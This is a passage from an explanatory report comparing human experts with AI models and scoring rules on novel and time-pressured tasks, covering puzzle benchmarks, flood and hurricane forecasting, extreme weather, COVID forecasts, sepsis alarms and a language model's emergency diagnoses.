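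People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, working at their own pace with pen and paper. The best models scored higher on one try. However, the researchers kept only questions that at least three of four people had solved, which raises the human score, and only questions that some earlier model had failed, which probably lowers the models' scores. They also never tested people's consistency. If a person had a 90.8% chance of answering each of four variants correctly and the errors were independent, that person would get all four right only 68% of the time. The 86% figure therefore shows that the models are less reliable than their headline accuracy suggests, but not that they are less reliable than people.

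People and models differed more clearly in the kinds of errors they made. Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, made up 73% of the models' wrong answers. People were best at the visual questions and worst at the mathematical ones, while the models showed the reverse order. This is one of the better arguments for keeping a human observer when someone has to interpret smoke, a damaged wing or a crowd, though most of the pictures were generated by AI and none showed an emergency.

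About 8% of the models' wrong answers came from solving the familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. People made this mistake too. Three out of four named a real treaty when asked about a treaty for an event that never happened.

Kelly and colleagues also reduced the amount of reasoning the models could do before answering, a rough equivalent of time pressure. GPT-6.2 Astra's strict score fell from 92% to 74%, but Google's Gemini 4 Neon did just as well with little reasoning as with a lot. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fell from 97.5% to 55% on mathematical and rule-following questions but only from 70% to 67% on visual ones. So some models, like chess players, lose deliberate reasoning when they have to hurry, and others don't. The researchers limited reasoning effort rather than time, so the results do not show how any of the models would perform against a real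 deadline.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Small changes to easy questions test only a mild kind of novelty. Researchers long used the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles by the computer scientist François Chollet, to argue that language models could not handle anything really new. Kim and colleagues still cited it in 2025 as evidence that the models fail at tasks children may solve. A few months later, Shidara and colleagues cited it to show that reasoning models were steadily improving.

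Mathematics now provides a harder test. Kelly and colleagues cite two AI results from 2026: progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The training data could not have contained a solution to either, so it is no longer plausible that AI systems fail in novel situations simply because they can only repeat what they have seen.

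However, an open mathematical problem is more forgiving than an emergency. All the relevant facts are given, the problem does not get worse while someone thinks, and a computer can check the answer, so a wrong attempt wastes only time. The pilots with the failing engine had to find out what was wrong while flying the aircraft, and they could not retry a bad landing. Success in mathematics is good evidence that a machine can invent a solution, but much weaker evidence that it would detect the problem or find the solution in time.

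### Novelty and a deadline together

Few of these experiments put novelty and time pressure together, and those that did were not designed to separate their effects.

| Experiment | What was new | Time pressure | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall recovery (Landman and colleagues) | Nothing, but the stall was unexpected | Seconds | Pilots |
| Landing with several failures | The combination and the landing | Minutes | Pilots |
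| Bridge with altered rules | A basic rule | Not varied | Expert and novice players |
| Speed chess | Nothing beyond ordinary positions | Seconds per move | Players of different strengths |
| mARC-QA (Kim and colleagues, Shidara and colleagues) | A detail that defeats the habitual answer | 72 seconds per question, for people only | Physicians and language models |
| Humanity's First Exam (Kelly and colleagues) | Small variations | None for people, less reasoning for models | People and language models |

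Only the landing test combined a substantially new problem with simulated physical danger that increased every second, but it compared two groups of pilots and did not test a machine. mARC-QA compared people and machines on misleading questions, but only the people had a time limit, and an exam question describes the situation in full. None of these experiments gave experts and an AI system the same novel emergency, information and deadline.

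Researchers could run such an experiment in a simulator by giving pilots and an AI system the landing problem with more or less time, and with failures they had or had not practised. The four combinations would show whether novelty and time pressure each hurt the pilots or the AI system more. The landing test suggests that the choice of pilots would matter a great deal, because a machine that landed safely half the time would have done much better than one group of pilots and much worse than the other.

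## Real-time forecasts of floods, hurricanes and epidemics

Weather agencies already run something like the missing experiment. Their forecasters predict dangerous events on a fixed schedule, computer models predict the same events, and the outcome is known within days. Because the agencies keep every forecast, their records include the false alarms that interviews with experts tend to leave out. But most floods and hurricanes resemble earlier ones, and forecasters have hours rather than seconds to decide.

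### Two flood studies that disagree

River forecasters at the US National Weather Service compare a physics-based model with readings from the river and correct it where the two disagree before issuing the forecast. Hydrologists call this having a forecaster in the loop. With a forecaster *over* the loop, the forecasts are automatic and a person intervenes only when necessary.

In *The Value of Forecasters-in-the-Loop in Real-Time Flood Forecasting*, Tran, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared machine-learning models with the forecasts of the California Nevada River Forecast Center. Earlier studies had mostly tested machine learning on past events against simplified models, which no agency would rely on during a flood. The comparison covered forecasts from 1 to 96 hours ahead and, according to the science magazine Eos, 50 river locations from 2012 to 2022. The forecasters did better at predicting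 river flow in general and at flood alerts, even when the machine-learning models received the rainfall that actually fell and the forecasters had to work from biased weather forecasts.

McEachran, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), a group based at the University of Minnesota, got a different result in the upper Midwest. *Knowledge‐Guided Machine Learning for Operational Flood Forecasting* compared the group's own AI model with official National Weather Service flood forecasts. The forecasters were more accurate for the first 12 to 18 hours, and the AI model was significantly more accurate after that.

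The studies also differ on when people are most useful. In California and Nevada, Eos reports, machine learning could do better than forecasters at very short range, but its accuracy declined quickly at longer ranges and the forecasters' advantage grew. In the Midwest, the forecasters did better at short range but fell behind as the range increased.

| | California and Nevada | Upper Midwest |
|---|---|---|
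| AI system | Machine-learning models | A network designed around how river basins store water |
| Rain data given to the AI | In some tests, the rain that actually fell | The same imperfect forecast the forecasters had |
| When forecasters did better | Up to 96 hours ahead, except perhaps at very short range | The first 12 to 18 hours |

The difference in rain data cannot explain the conflict, because knowing the actual rainfall should have helped the AI in California, where it lost. But it could have hurt slightly if the model was trained on one kind of weather data and then given another. *AIFL*, which describes a global river model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, treats the move from reconstructed past weather to forecast weather as a shift that training must address.

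The design of the AI models probably matters more. *Hierarchically Disentangled Recurrent Network for Factorizing System Dynamics of Multi-scale Systems* (Ghosh, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Minnesota model. One part estimates the basin's current state from six months of temperature, rain and river flow. It processes these data on three time scales because surface runoff changes within hours, while snow that falls in December may not reach the river until April. Another part combines the estimate with the weather forecast to predict the next seven days of flow.

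They tested the model on 14 river basins, mostly with data from 2012 to 2019, and scored it by its Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(*ŷ* − *y*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²,

where *ŷ* is the predicted flow, *y* the actual flow and *ȳ* the average flow. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that always gives the average scores 0. The Minnesota model averaged 0.79. A standard neural network for sequences, known as an LSTM, averaged 0.62, or 0.73 when it also received recent river readings. The Weather Service's physics-based model, running without a forecaster, averaged 0.53.

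The averages hide large differences between rivers. On one river the physics-based model scored 0.16 and the Minnesota model 0.84, while on another they scored 0.59 and 0.60. The standard network without river readings did worse than the physics-based model in five of the 14 basins. The choice of network and rivers could therefore determine whether a study favors machine learning.

Geography may also have favoured the AI in the Midwest. Ghosh and colleagues found that their design's largest improvement over the standard network with river readings was in cold, dry basins, where water stays in snow and soil for a long time and a long memory helps. Many western rivers also have reservoirs, and dam releases depend on people's decisions as well as the weather. In related work, some of the California researchers found that Google's flood model generally underpredicted flood flows when used alone.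 It took no account of reservoirs, elevation or vegetation, according to AGU's *AI boosts National Weather Model flood prediction accuracy sixfold*. A forecaster who knows about a planned release has information that such a model lacks.

### What the forecaster contributes

Tran and colleagues credit the forecasters' expertise with keeping the forecasts reliable despite poor rainfall data, and they call human expertise irreplaceable. Their comparison is between a person working with a physics-based model and an AI working alone, so it can't establish how much the person added. If *F* is the accuracy of the forecaster with the physics-based model, *P* that of the physics-based model alone and *A* that of the AI, then

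*F* − *A* = (*F* − *P*) + (*P* − *A*).

Both flood studies report the difference in accuracy between the human forecasters and the AI. The human contribution is the difference in accuracy between the forecasters and the physics-based model. In California, this contribution could be large, zero or even negative if the physics-based model was much better suited to those rivers than the AI was.

Results from the Midwest hint that forecasters' judgment improves flood forecasts. The physics-based model alone scored well below the AI in the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, yet forecasters using a physics-based model beat the AI for the first half-day or more. But the unassisted model lacked the recent river readings that forecasters use. A computer can use them too, and adding them raised the standard network's score from 0.62 to 0.73 with no human help. Some of what looks like expert judgment could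 therefore be the effect of having those readings.

An agency could find out whether its forecasters improve on the model by saving the model's output before they adjust it and scoring both versions, ideally alongside a version with automatic corrections. Scoring busy days separately would also help, because a forecaster may have little time to adjust each forecast when many rivers flood at once. The University of Minnesota's *AI model could revolutionize flood forecasting* (2026) describes manual adjustment as labour-intensive and hard to scale up in weather emergencies.

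*Community HydroAgent* (2026) instead writes down the forecasters' judgment. Its system, CHA-Flood, uses language models within explicit hydrological rules. It sorts past floods by size and prepares suitable model settings for each type. When a new flood begins, it finds past events with similar rain, soil wetness and river levels, estimates a plausible range for the peak, and uses that range to choose the settings. A human forecaster reviews the result. In tests on the South Yamhill River in Oregon, the observed peaks and volumes fell within the estimated ranges. Like the list of infection signs that researchers compiled from neonatal nurses, this suggests that part of an expert's skill can be turned into a procedure. However, the procedure relies on similar past floods, so it would have the least guidance in a flood unlike any of them.

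### Hurricane tracks

The US National Hurricane Center publishes the most detailed record of people and models forecasting the same emergencies. Every six hours during a storm, its forecasters predict where the centre will be and how strong the winds will be, up to five days ahead. They have three hours to prepare each forecast, and some models don't finish in time. The main American global model, for example, finishes about an hour after the forecast goes out, so the forecasters use its previous run, shifted to match the storm's current position.

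In 2025 the forecasters began using AI weather models, including one that Google DeepMind developed with the Hurricane Center. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compares the official forecasts with DeepMind's and others for the same storms and times. The table gives the average distance, in nautical miles, between the storms' predicted and actual positions.

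| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

Cangialosi and colleagues write that DeepMind's model "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic forecasts from 12 to 72 hours, which understates the difference. From 24 to 72 hours, the model's errors were 15% to 18% smaller than the official ones. It was a good year for the official forecasts, yet their errors at those ranges were only 5% to 9% below their average for the previous five years.

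The sample is small, though. The Atlantic comparison covers 193 forecasts made 12 hours ahead and 59 made five days ahead, from only 11 storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction.

The official forecasts also do not measure unaided human skill, because the forecasters could often see DeepMind's prediction before issuing their own, just as the bail judges saw the algorithm's advice. Copying the model would have reduced the forecasters' average track errors in the Atlantic at one to three days. They could not have known this early in the season, when the model had no record in real operations and was not always available on time.

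The forecasters did better than nearly all other guidance. Before AI, the best guidance usually came from consensus aids, which combine several models, sometimes weighting them by past performance. In 2025, the official Atlantic track forecasts were more accurate than the best such aid, HCCA, at every range up to four days, by margins ranging from under 1% to about 7%. Some of that margin may have come from the forecasters seeing DeepMind's model.

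In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett* (2026), Hogsett said the official forecast was more skilful and consistent than any individual model. The Hurricane Center's own figures contradict this for track accuracy in 2025. Consistency is a better defence of the official forecast. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) explains that forecasters deliberately give up a little accuracy to avoid forecasts that swing back and forth. For example, if the models suddenly move a storm's landfall 100 miles east, the forecaster might move the official track only 50. The official forecast is then 50 miles off if the models are right, but it has half their error if the shift proves temporary. Officials who have to order evacuations may well prefer the steadier forecast, but a score based on distance alone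 doesn't measure steadiness.

### Rapid intensification

A storm's strength is harder to predict than its path, but human forecasters have done better against the models on strength. In the Atlantic in 2025, official wind forecasts were more accurate than DeepMind's at 12 hours ahead and about as accurate from 24 hours onwards. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts were more accurate at every range.

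The most dangerous errors come from rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots (35 mph) in 24 hours. A town may prepare for a moderate hurricane and face a severe one the next day. Cangialosi and colleagues measure these forecasts with the critical success index:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms).

If forecasters predict 15 episodes, 10 of which happen, and miss another 10, the index is 10 / (10 + 10 + 5) = 0.4. In both the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts detected more episodes of rapid intensification from 2023 to 2025 and had a higher index than the models in the comparison.

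The result is good evidence that forecasters were better than the older guidance at predicting rapid intensification, the kind of sudden danger where people expect humans to have an advantage. It is not good evidence that they were better than the best AI. Cangialosi and colleagues do not name DeepMind's model in their discussion of the 2023–2025 comparisons, and the model could not have competed over all three years because it first ran in 2025 and missed the start of that season.

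The index also covers only storms that intensified rapidly at some point, so it excludes false alarms for storms that never did. This is a mild form of the forecaster's dilemma. A separate comparison avoids much of this problem by including every case in which rapid intensification was happening or forecast. In that comparison, the official forecasts had smaller errors than the models at nearly every range in the Atlantic. In the eastern Pacific, they were among the best up to 36 hours ahead, but some models did better after that, in a small number of cases.

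Rapid intensification is also familiar to forecasters. The Atlantic had 23 episodes in 2025 alone. Forecasters may have learned its signs much as fire commanders learn the signs of a spreading fire, but they still miss some episodes badly. In June 2025, they underestimated how much Hurricane Erick would strengthen before it reached southern Mexico.

### The 2026 season

DeepMind's model increased its lead in 2026. By 6 September, its five-day track forecasts across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific had errors up to 30% smaller than those of the official forecasts, Local 10 reported from figures compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Hurricane Center. The model and the forecasters were roughly equal at predicting wind strength. HCCA, which corrects its component models for their recent biases, gave the best intensity guidance, ahead of both.

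A forecast with a smaller average error is not necessarily better in every respect. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to the western Hawaiian islands in September, DeepMind's model had the most accurate track overall, but its early forecasts jumped around. The official forecast moved steadily east, and Franklin thought it had settled on the right track sooner.

A month later, Hurricane Isaias gave the AI models their clearest success. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that conventional models at first forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start. Isaias came ashore near Destin, Florida, on 9 October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours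 three days ahead. The two main physics-based systems put landfall too far west and at least 24 hours too late.

In mid-October, DeepMind's model was still more accurate than the official track forecasts in both oceans, according to Lowry. This result is preliminary. The Hurricane Center's full report on 2025 did not appear until 30 March 2026, and the one for 2026 may take as long.

The AI model's track forecasts remained accurate even though the season was unusual. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) describes a very strong El Niño, a warming of the tropical Pacific that affects storms in both the Pacific and the Atlantic. The Atlantic had only one hurricane. The eastern Pacific had eight major hurricanes, twice the average, and total storm activity in the eastern and central Pacific broke the record set in 2018, according to WeatherNation's *2026 Hurricane Season Wrap-Up* (2026).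 These conditions mainly changed how often strong storms occurred rather than how storms moved once they had formed, so a model trained on past storms may not have had to predict anything it had never seen.

### Weather beyond the record

AI models have more trouble when the weather exceeds past records. Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several learned weather models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, with the European Centre's physics-based model on record-breaking heat, cold and wind. The physics-based model had smaller errors at nearly all forecast ranges. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be, and their errors grew as events exceeded the old record by more.

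One reason lies in how these models learn. Many of them train by minimising squared error, which favours the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that in certain conditions the temperature reaches 38 °C four times out of five and 45 °C the fifth time. The best forecast by this measure is

0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 45 = 39.4 °C,

so the model never predicts 45 °C, and when the extreme day comes it is 5.6 degrees too low. A single run of a physics-based model describes one possible course of the weather and can reach 45 °C, though sometimes on the wrong day.

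AI models can also fail in unprecedented events because their training data contains no examples of them. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training versions of an AI weather model, FourCastNet, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version's training data included all storms, while another's excluded tropical cyclones stronger than Category 2 anywhere in the world. Both versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, but the second could not extrapolate from weaker storms to forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

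Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the model without the strong storms from one ocean region at a time. These versions had some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in that region, apparently because they had learned from such storms elsewhere. An event with no local precedent can therefore still resemble events in the model's training data. Category 5 storms are rare, but decades of global data contain a fair number of them, which may help explain why AI could forecast Hurricane Melissa well in 2025. Melissa was a Category 5 storm when it approached Jamaica. Hogsett called it very difficult to forecast, but says the AI models identified its likely track and strength very early.

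The weakness may also be easier to correct than it looks. The European Centre's AI model predicted storm strength less accurately than a simple estimate from past averages, according to Local 10. In August 2026 its developers added a correction that cut the error to about a third of its previous level in tests on 2025 storms. The correction is based on past storms, so it might not be enough for a storm stronger than any of them. Zhang and colleagues' results come from models that issue a single value and may not hold for models that issue a range.

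No human forecaster took part in these comparisons of extremes. A physics-based computer model performed best, so the results support using such models for unprecedented weather, but they don't show whether an expert would improve on them. The obvious role for a person is to decide when to trust which model, which would not have been easy in October 2026. A forecaster who had heard that AI struggles with extremes, and so relied on the main physics-based systems for Isaias, would have forecast the storm in the wrong place and a day late.

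### COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland

An epidemic of a new virus is closer to a novel emergency than most hurricanes are. For *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, Bosse and colleagues (2022) asked researchers and volunteers during the winter of 2020–21 to predict weekly cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead. They combined the answers into a crowd forecast and compared it with the combined forecast (an ensemble) of modelling teams for the same weeks.

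Everyone gave a range of possible values rather than a single number. For a 90% interval from *l* to *u* and an outcome *y* above it, the score is

(*u* − *l*) + 20 × (*y* − *u*),

and lower is better. If the outcome lies inside the interval, the score is just the interval's width. Suppose there are 130,000 cases. A forecaster who said 100,000 to 140,000 scores 40,000. One who said 120,000 to 128,000 scores 8,000 + 20 × 2,000 = 48,000, because the penalty for missing by 2,000 outweighs the benefit of the narrower range. The weighted interval score that Bosse and colleagues used combines such scores for several intervals with the error of the central estimate.

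Two weeks ahead, the crowd's forecasts of cases scored 11% better than the ensemble's, even though the crowd was overconfident. Its forecasts of deaths scored 26% worse.

A likely explanation is that future cases depend on how people behave and what governments do, and a person who reads the news may know about a coming lockdown before it affects any data. Such broken-leg cues would help much less with deaths, because most people who will die of COVID-19 in the next two weeks have already caught it. Predicting deaths is therefore largely a matter of applying a delay and a fatality rate to recorded cases, which a model does more consistently than a person.

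This interpretation is plausible, but it rests on two numbers from two countries in one winter, and Bosse and colleagues did not test it. By October 2020 the forecasters also had more than half a year of data on the virus, so the study does not show how they would have performed in the first weeks, when an expert's knowledge of other diseases might have helped most. The models also involved human judgment, since, as Bosse and colleagues point out, researchers build and refine them and often adjust their output.

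### World events

People and AI systems also compete to forecast politics, economics and other world events. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting contest that no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). In a separate comparison on questions from May to August, ten professional forecasters finished 0.26 points per question ahead of the ten best AI systems, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, 2026). About a year earlier, the gap had been 20 points.

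Many of these questions concern events with no close precedent, but like the open problems in mathematics, they do not test how well people or systems perform in an emergency. The organisers have already decided what to ask and how to judge the answer, so nobody has to notice that something is wrong or act before a river rises.

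## Emergency physicians against risk scores, alarms and language models

Unlike forecasters, who know in advance what they have to predict, emergency department staff have to notice what is wrong with a patient, often within minutes. Hospital records later show who was right. Hospitals use many kinds of decision aid, from nine-item risk scores to alarms that run all day. But most patients have known diseases, so comparing physicians with these aids reveals more about fast decisions than about decisions in novel emergencies.

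### Decision rules that few researchers compared with doctors

Emergency medicine has many decision rules, which are short checklists or scores that help a doctor decide, for example, whether to order a scan. Researchers seldom check whether a rule does better than a doctor without it. Schriger, Elder and Cooper reviewed 2,060 research articles that the *Annals of Emergency Medicine* published from 1998 to 2015. According to the abstract in JournalFeed's *Decision Aids Rarely Beat Clinical Judgment* (2017), 171 of the articles evaluated a decision aid. Forty of these used existing databases, which made a comparison with doctors' judgment impossible. Only 15 of the other 131 included one. Schriger and colleagues found six more comparisons published separately, and the aid did better than the doctors in 2 of the 21.

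The two successful aids were a neural network for patients with chest pain, which was too unwieldy for wide use, and the Canadian C-Spine Rule, which identifies injured patients who need a scan of the neck. ACEP Now's *Published Clinical Decision Aids May Lack Validation* (2018) reports that six aids clearly did worse than the doctors and the rest did about as well, though poor study design may have hidden real differences between the doctors and the aids that seemed to match them.

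Emergency medicine therefore looks like an exception to the general finding in favour of formulas, but Schriger and colleagues made a different comparison from Meehl's. Meehl compared two ways of combining information, while many of the aids in the emergency studies were single blood tests or scans. A doctor who has examined the patient may well do better than one test.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* is closer to Meehl's comparison because it covers only formal rules. It too found that rules were rarely better than doctors. Of its 31 studies, nine concerned blood clots in the lungs and six clots in deep veins. The others covered conditions such as appendicitis, broken ankles and influenza, all of them long familiar to doctors.

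### The first fifteen minutes

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. In *Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (2024), Knack and colleagues tested how well emergency physicians recognise it. The study covered 2,484 critically ill patients at one city hospital and excluded patients with injuries or an obvious diagnosis. Fifteen minutes after a patient arrived, the physician rated the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100. Of these patients, 275 left hospital with a diagnosis of sepsis.

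The researchers compared the physicians with several scores using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The physicians' AUC was 0.90, compared with 0.66 or 0.67 for four standard screening scores and 0.84 for a regression model with automatically selected variables. Using an hour's data made no meaningful difference.

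The standard scores use few facts. qSOFA, for example, counts only fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The regression model closed about three-quarters of the gap between qSOFA and the physicians, so most of the physicians' lead seems to have come from how crude the score is. The remaining gap of 0.06 could come from things the physicians saw but nobody recorded, such as how ill a patient looked. A better formula might also have closed it.

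Using the final diagnosis as the outcome may have favoured the physicians a little, because the doctors who made it could usually read the emergency physician's notes, and an early suspicion of sepsis leads to tests that make the diagnosis more likely. Even so, the result is good evidence that experts can judge quickly and well under pressure. It also fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, because sepsis has recognisable signs, emergency physicians see it often, and they can usually find out within days whether they were right.

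### Information outside the score

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test of whether experts use information that a formula lacks. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. The Glasgow-Blatchford score helps emergency physicians decide whether to admit such patients. It combines nine facts, including blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin, into a number from 0 to 23. Guidelines say that patients with a score of 0 or 1 can safely go home.

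Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted sending a patient home as correct if the patient neither died nor had to come back within 30 days. About 42% of patients had one of these bad outcomes. The table converts the published rates into approximate numbers for 1,000 patients.

| Who is admitted | Wrongly sent home | Wrongly admitted | Correct decisions |
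|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the physicians chose | 4 | 441 | 55% |
| Everyone with a score above 1 | 8 | 389 | 60% |
| Everyone with a score above 7 | 113 | 93 | 79% |

The physicians had the lowest share of correct decisions, but they were avoiding the more dangerous error. The rule with the most correct decisions would have sent home more than a hundred people per thousand who needed care. The fairest comparison is with the guideline's threshold, which would have spared about 50 patients an unnecessary stay but missed roughly four more cases.

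The test of expertise doesn't depend on which side is more accurate. Let *X* be the nine facts, *D* the physician's decision and *Y* what happened to the patient. If physicians add nothing to the nine facts, then

P(*Y* | *X*, *D*) = P(*Y* | *X*),

which means that once we know the nine facts, the physician's decision tells us nothing more about the patient's risk. To check this, Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the physicians' decisions within each pair. A swap changes the number of errors only if the physicians admitted just one of the two patients and just one had a bad outcome. If the physicians had no extra information, they would have admitted the right patient in about half of those pairs.

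Among 1,000 identical pairs, 44 met this condition, and the physicians had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The chance of doing at least that well by coin toss is about one in 18 billion. In lens model terms, the physicians had some insight (*C* above zero), which researchers had seldom found in other fields.

However, the result applies only to those nine facts. Alur and colleagues mention blood thinners, which make bleeding worse, as an example of outside information. A physician can learn whether the patient takes them by asking, but a longer formula could include that too. The test does not distinguish such facts from impressions that nobody could write down.

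The extra information also improved predictions less than one might expect. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted the same patients into seven groups that simple decision trees could not usefully divide further. Adding the physicians' decisions to the predictions lowered the average squared error from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians may have had useful information about some patients but lost the benefit by being cautious or inconsistent with other patients.

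This suggested asking the physician only about the patients for whom it helps most. One such rule decided automatically for 86% of patients and left one group to the physician. It wrongly admitted 54% of the patients who could have gone home, while physicians alone wrongly admitted 77%. But it caught only 97.4% of the patients who needed care, and guidelines call for at least 99%. Alur and colleagues also assume that future patients will resemble past ones. In an outbreak of a new disease, physicians could still examine patients and ask questions, but neither they nor the researchers would know which answers mattered.

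### A sepsis alarm that relied on doctors' suspicions

The sepsis model made by Epic, a medical record software company, is one of the most widely used prediction systems in US hospitals. Its first version calculated a risk score from a patient's record every 20 minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more out of 100 set off an alert.

The model's inputs included doctors' actions, such as prescribing antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics and a blood culture may already suspect sepsis, so a model can look accurate by picking up that suspicion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, checked for this in 77,582 hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They scored the model on all its predictions, then only on those made before the patient met the official criteria for sepsis, and finally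 only on those made before any order that suggested a doctor suspected sepsis.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first suspicious order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model was no better than guessing before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed an order that showed this suspicion before the patient met the criteria.

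Copying doctors explains only part of the drop. Early in a stay, the record also contains less information, and the signs of illness may not have appeared yet. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a second model that used vital signs, nursing scores and patient history but not doctors' orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 when they removed the later predictions, while that of Epic's model fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the decline in Epic's model apparently came from the difficulty of predicting sepsis early, and the rest from the loss of clues from doctors.

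A model that depends on doctors' decisions in this way may appear to work well as long as they recognise the disease and order the usual tests. If a new disease confuses the doctors, the model would lose the clues it takes from those decisions, and the hospital would not have the independent second opinion it expected.

Epic replied that other organisations had published evidence of the model's positive impact, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*. An alarm can help even if it is no better than doctors at spotting sepsis, for example by prompting busy staff to act on what they already suspect. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies of deaths and found that hospitals' use of sepsis alerts was associated with a 19% lower risk of death. The studies covered alert systems in general, not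 only Epic's, and hospitals that install an alarm may improve their treatment of sepsis in other ways at the same time.

Epic has since released a second version. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested it on 31,951 hospital visits in the Boston area in 2024, while the alerts were hidden from staff. The usual method of measuring accuracy uses only the highest score from each visit, and it gave an AUC of 0.86. For patients with sepsis, though, this method includes only scores from the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out earlier false alarms. When the researchers instead checked the predictions hour by hour for whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

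Other hospitals got better results. Tuttle and colleagues cite one study of four hospital systems in which the new version had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions, and another in which the AUC reached 0.84 after the model was adjusted to local patients. How well the model performs seems to depend heavily on where it is used and how researchers measure accuracy.

Timing remains a problem. The new version flagged 62% of the sepsis cases, typically two hours before onset. But *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of seven hours before the official onset. The survey and the Boston study involved different patients, and acting early is easier on paper than on a busy ward. Still, if the figures are roughly comparable, many of the alerts would come after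 a good clinician had already started treatment.

The official onset of sepsis depends on what doctors do. Under the definition Tuttle and colleagues used, a patient counts as having sepsis only once someone has ordered a culture and antibiotics and the patient's condition has worsened. A patient whose sepsis every doctor missed would count as not having it, and an alarm that caught it would count as a false alarm. This makes it hard to show that a model detects sepsis that doctors miss.

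### A language model as a second opinion

Sepsis alarms predict one condition, whereas a language model can read a patient's notes and suggest any diagnosis, which is closer to what an emergency physician does. *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, with two experienced internal medicine specialists, using the records of 76 real patients at a Boston hospital.

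An earlier version of the study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), describes the method in more detail. The researchers drew a random sample of patients who came to the emergency department over two weeks and were then admitted to a general ward or intensive care. They took each patient's record at three stages. At triage, where a nurse decides how urgently a patient needs a doctor, the record contained the patient's age and sex, vital signs, main complaint and the nurse's notes. The second stage added the emergency physician's examination and reasoning, along with test results, and the third added the admission notes.

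At each stage, the model and the two physicians listed up to five possible diagnoses from the same text. A computer program put all the lists into the same format to hide who wrote them. Two other physicians, who had worked out the correct diagnosis from the full record, then scored the lists. For 84% of the lists, one scorer could not tell whether the author was a person or a machine, and for the other scorer the figure was 94%. The table gives the share of lists that contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it.

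| Stage | o1 | First physician | Second physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Emergency physician's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, the stage with the least information and the most urgency. It was right about 51 patients there, compared with 42 and 38 for the two physicians. This is a clear advantage, but the sample is small and two physicians cannot represent the whole profession. At the two later stages, the physicians differed from each other by nine percentage points.

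Like Epic's alarm, o1 relied on what people had already noticed. The nurse's triage record included a presumptive diagnosis, and the later records contained other doctors' reasoning. But the two physicians had the same help, and o1's lead over them was largest where the record contained the least help, so copying is unlikely to explain its success.

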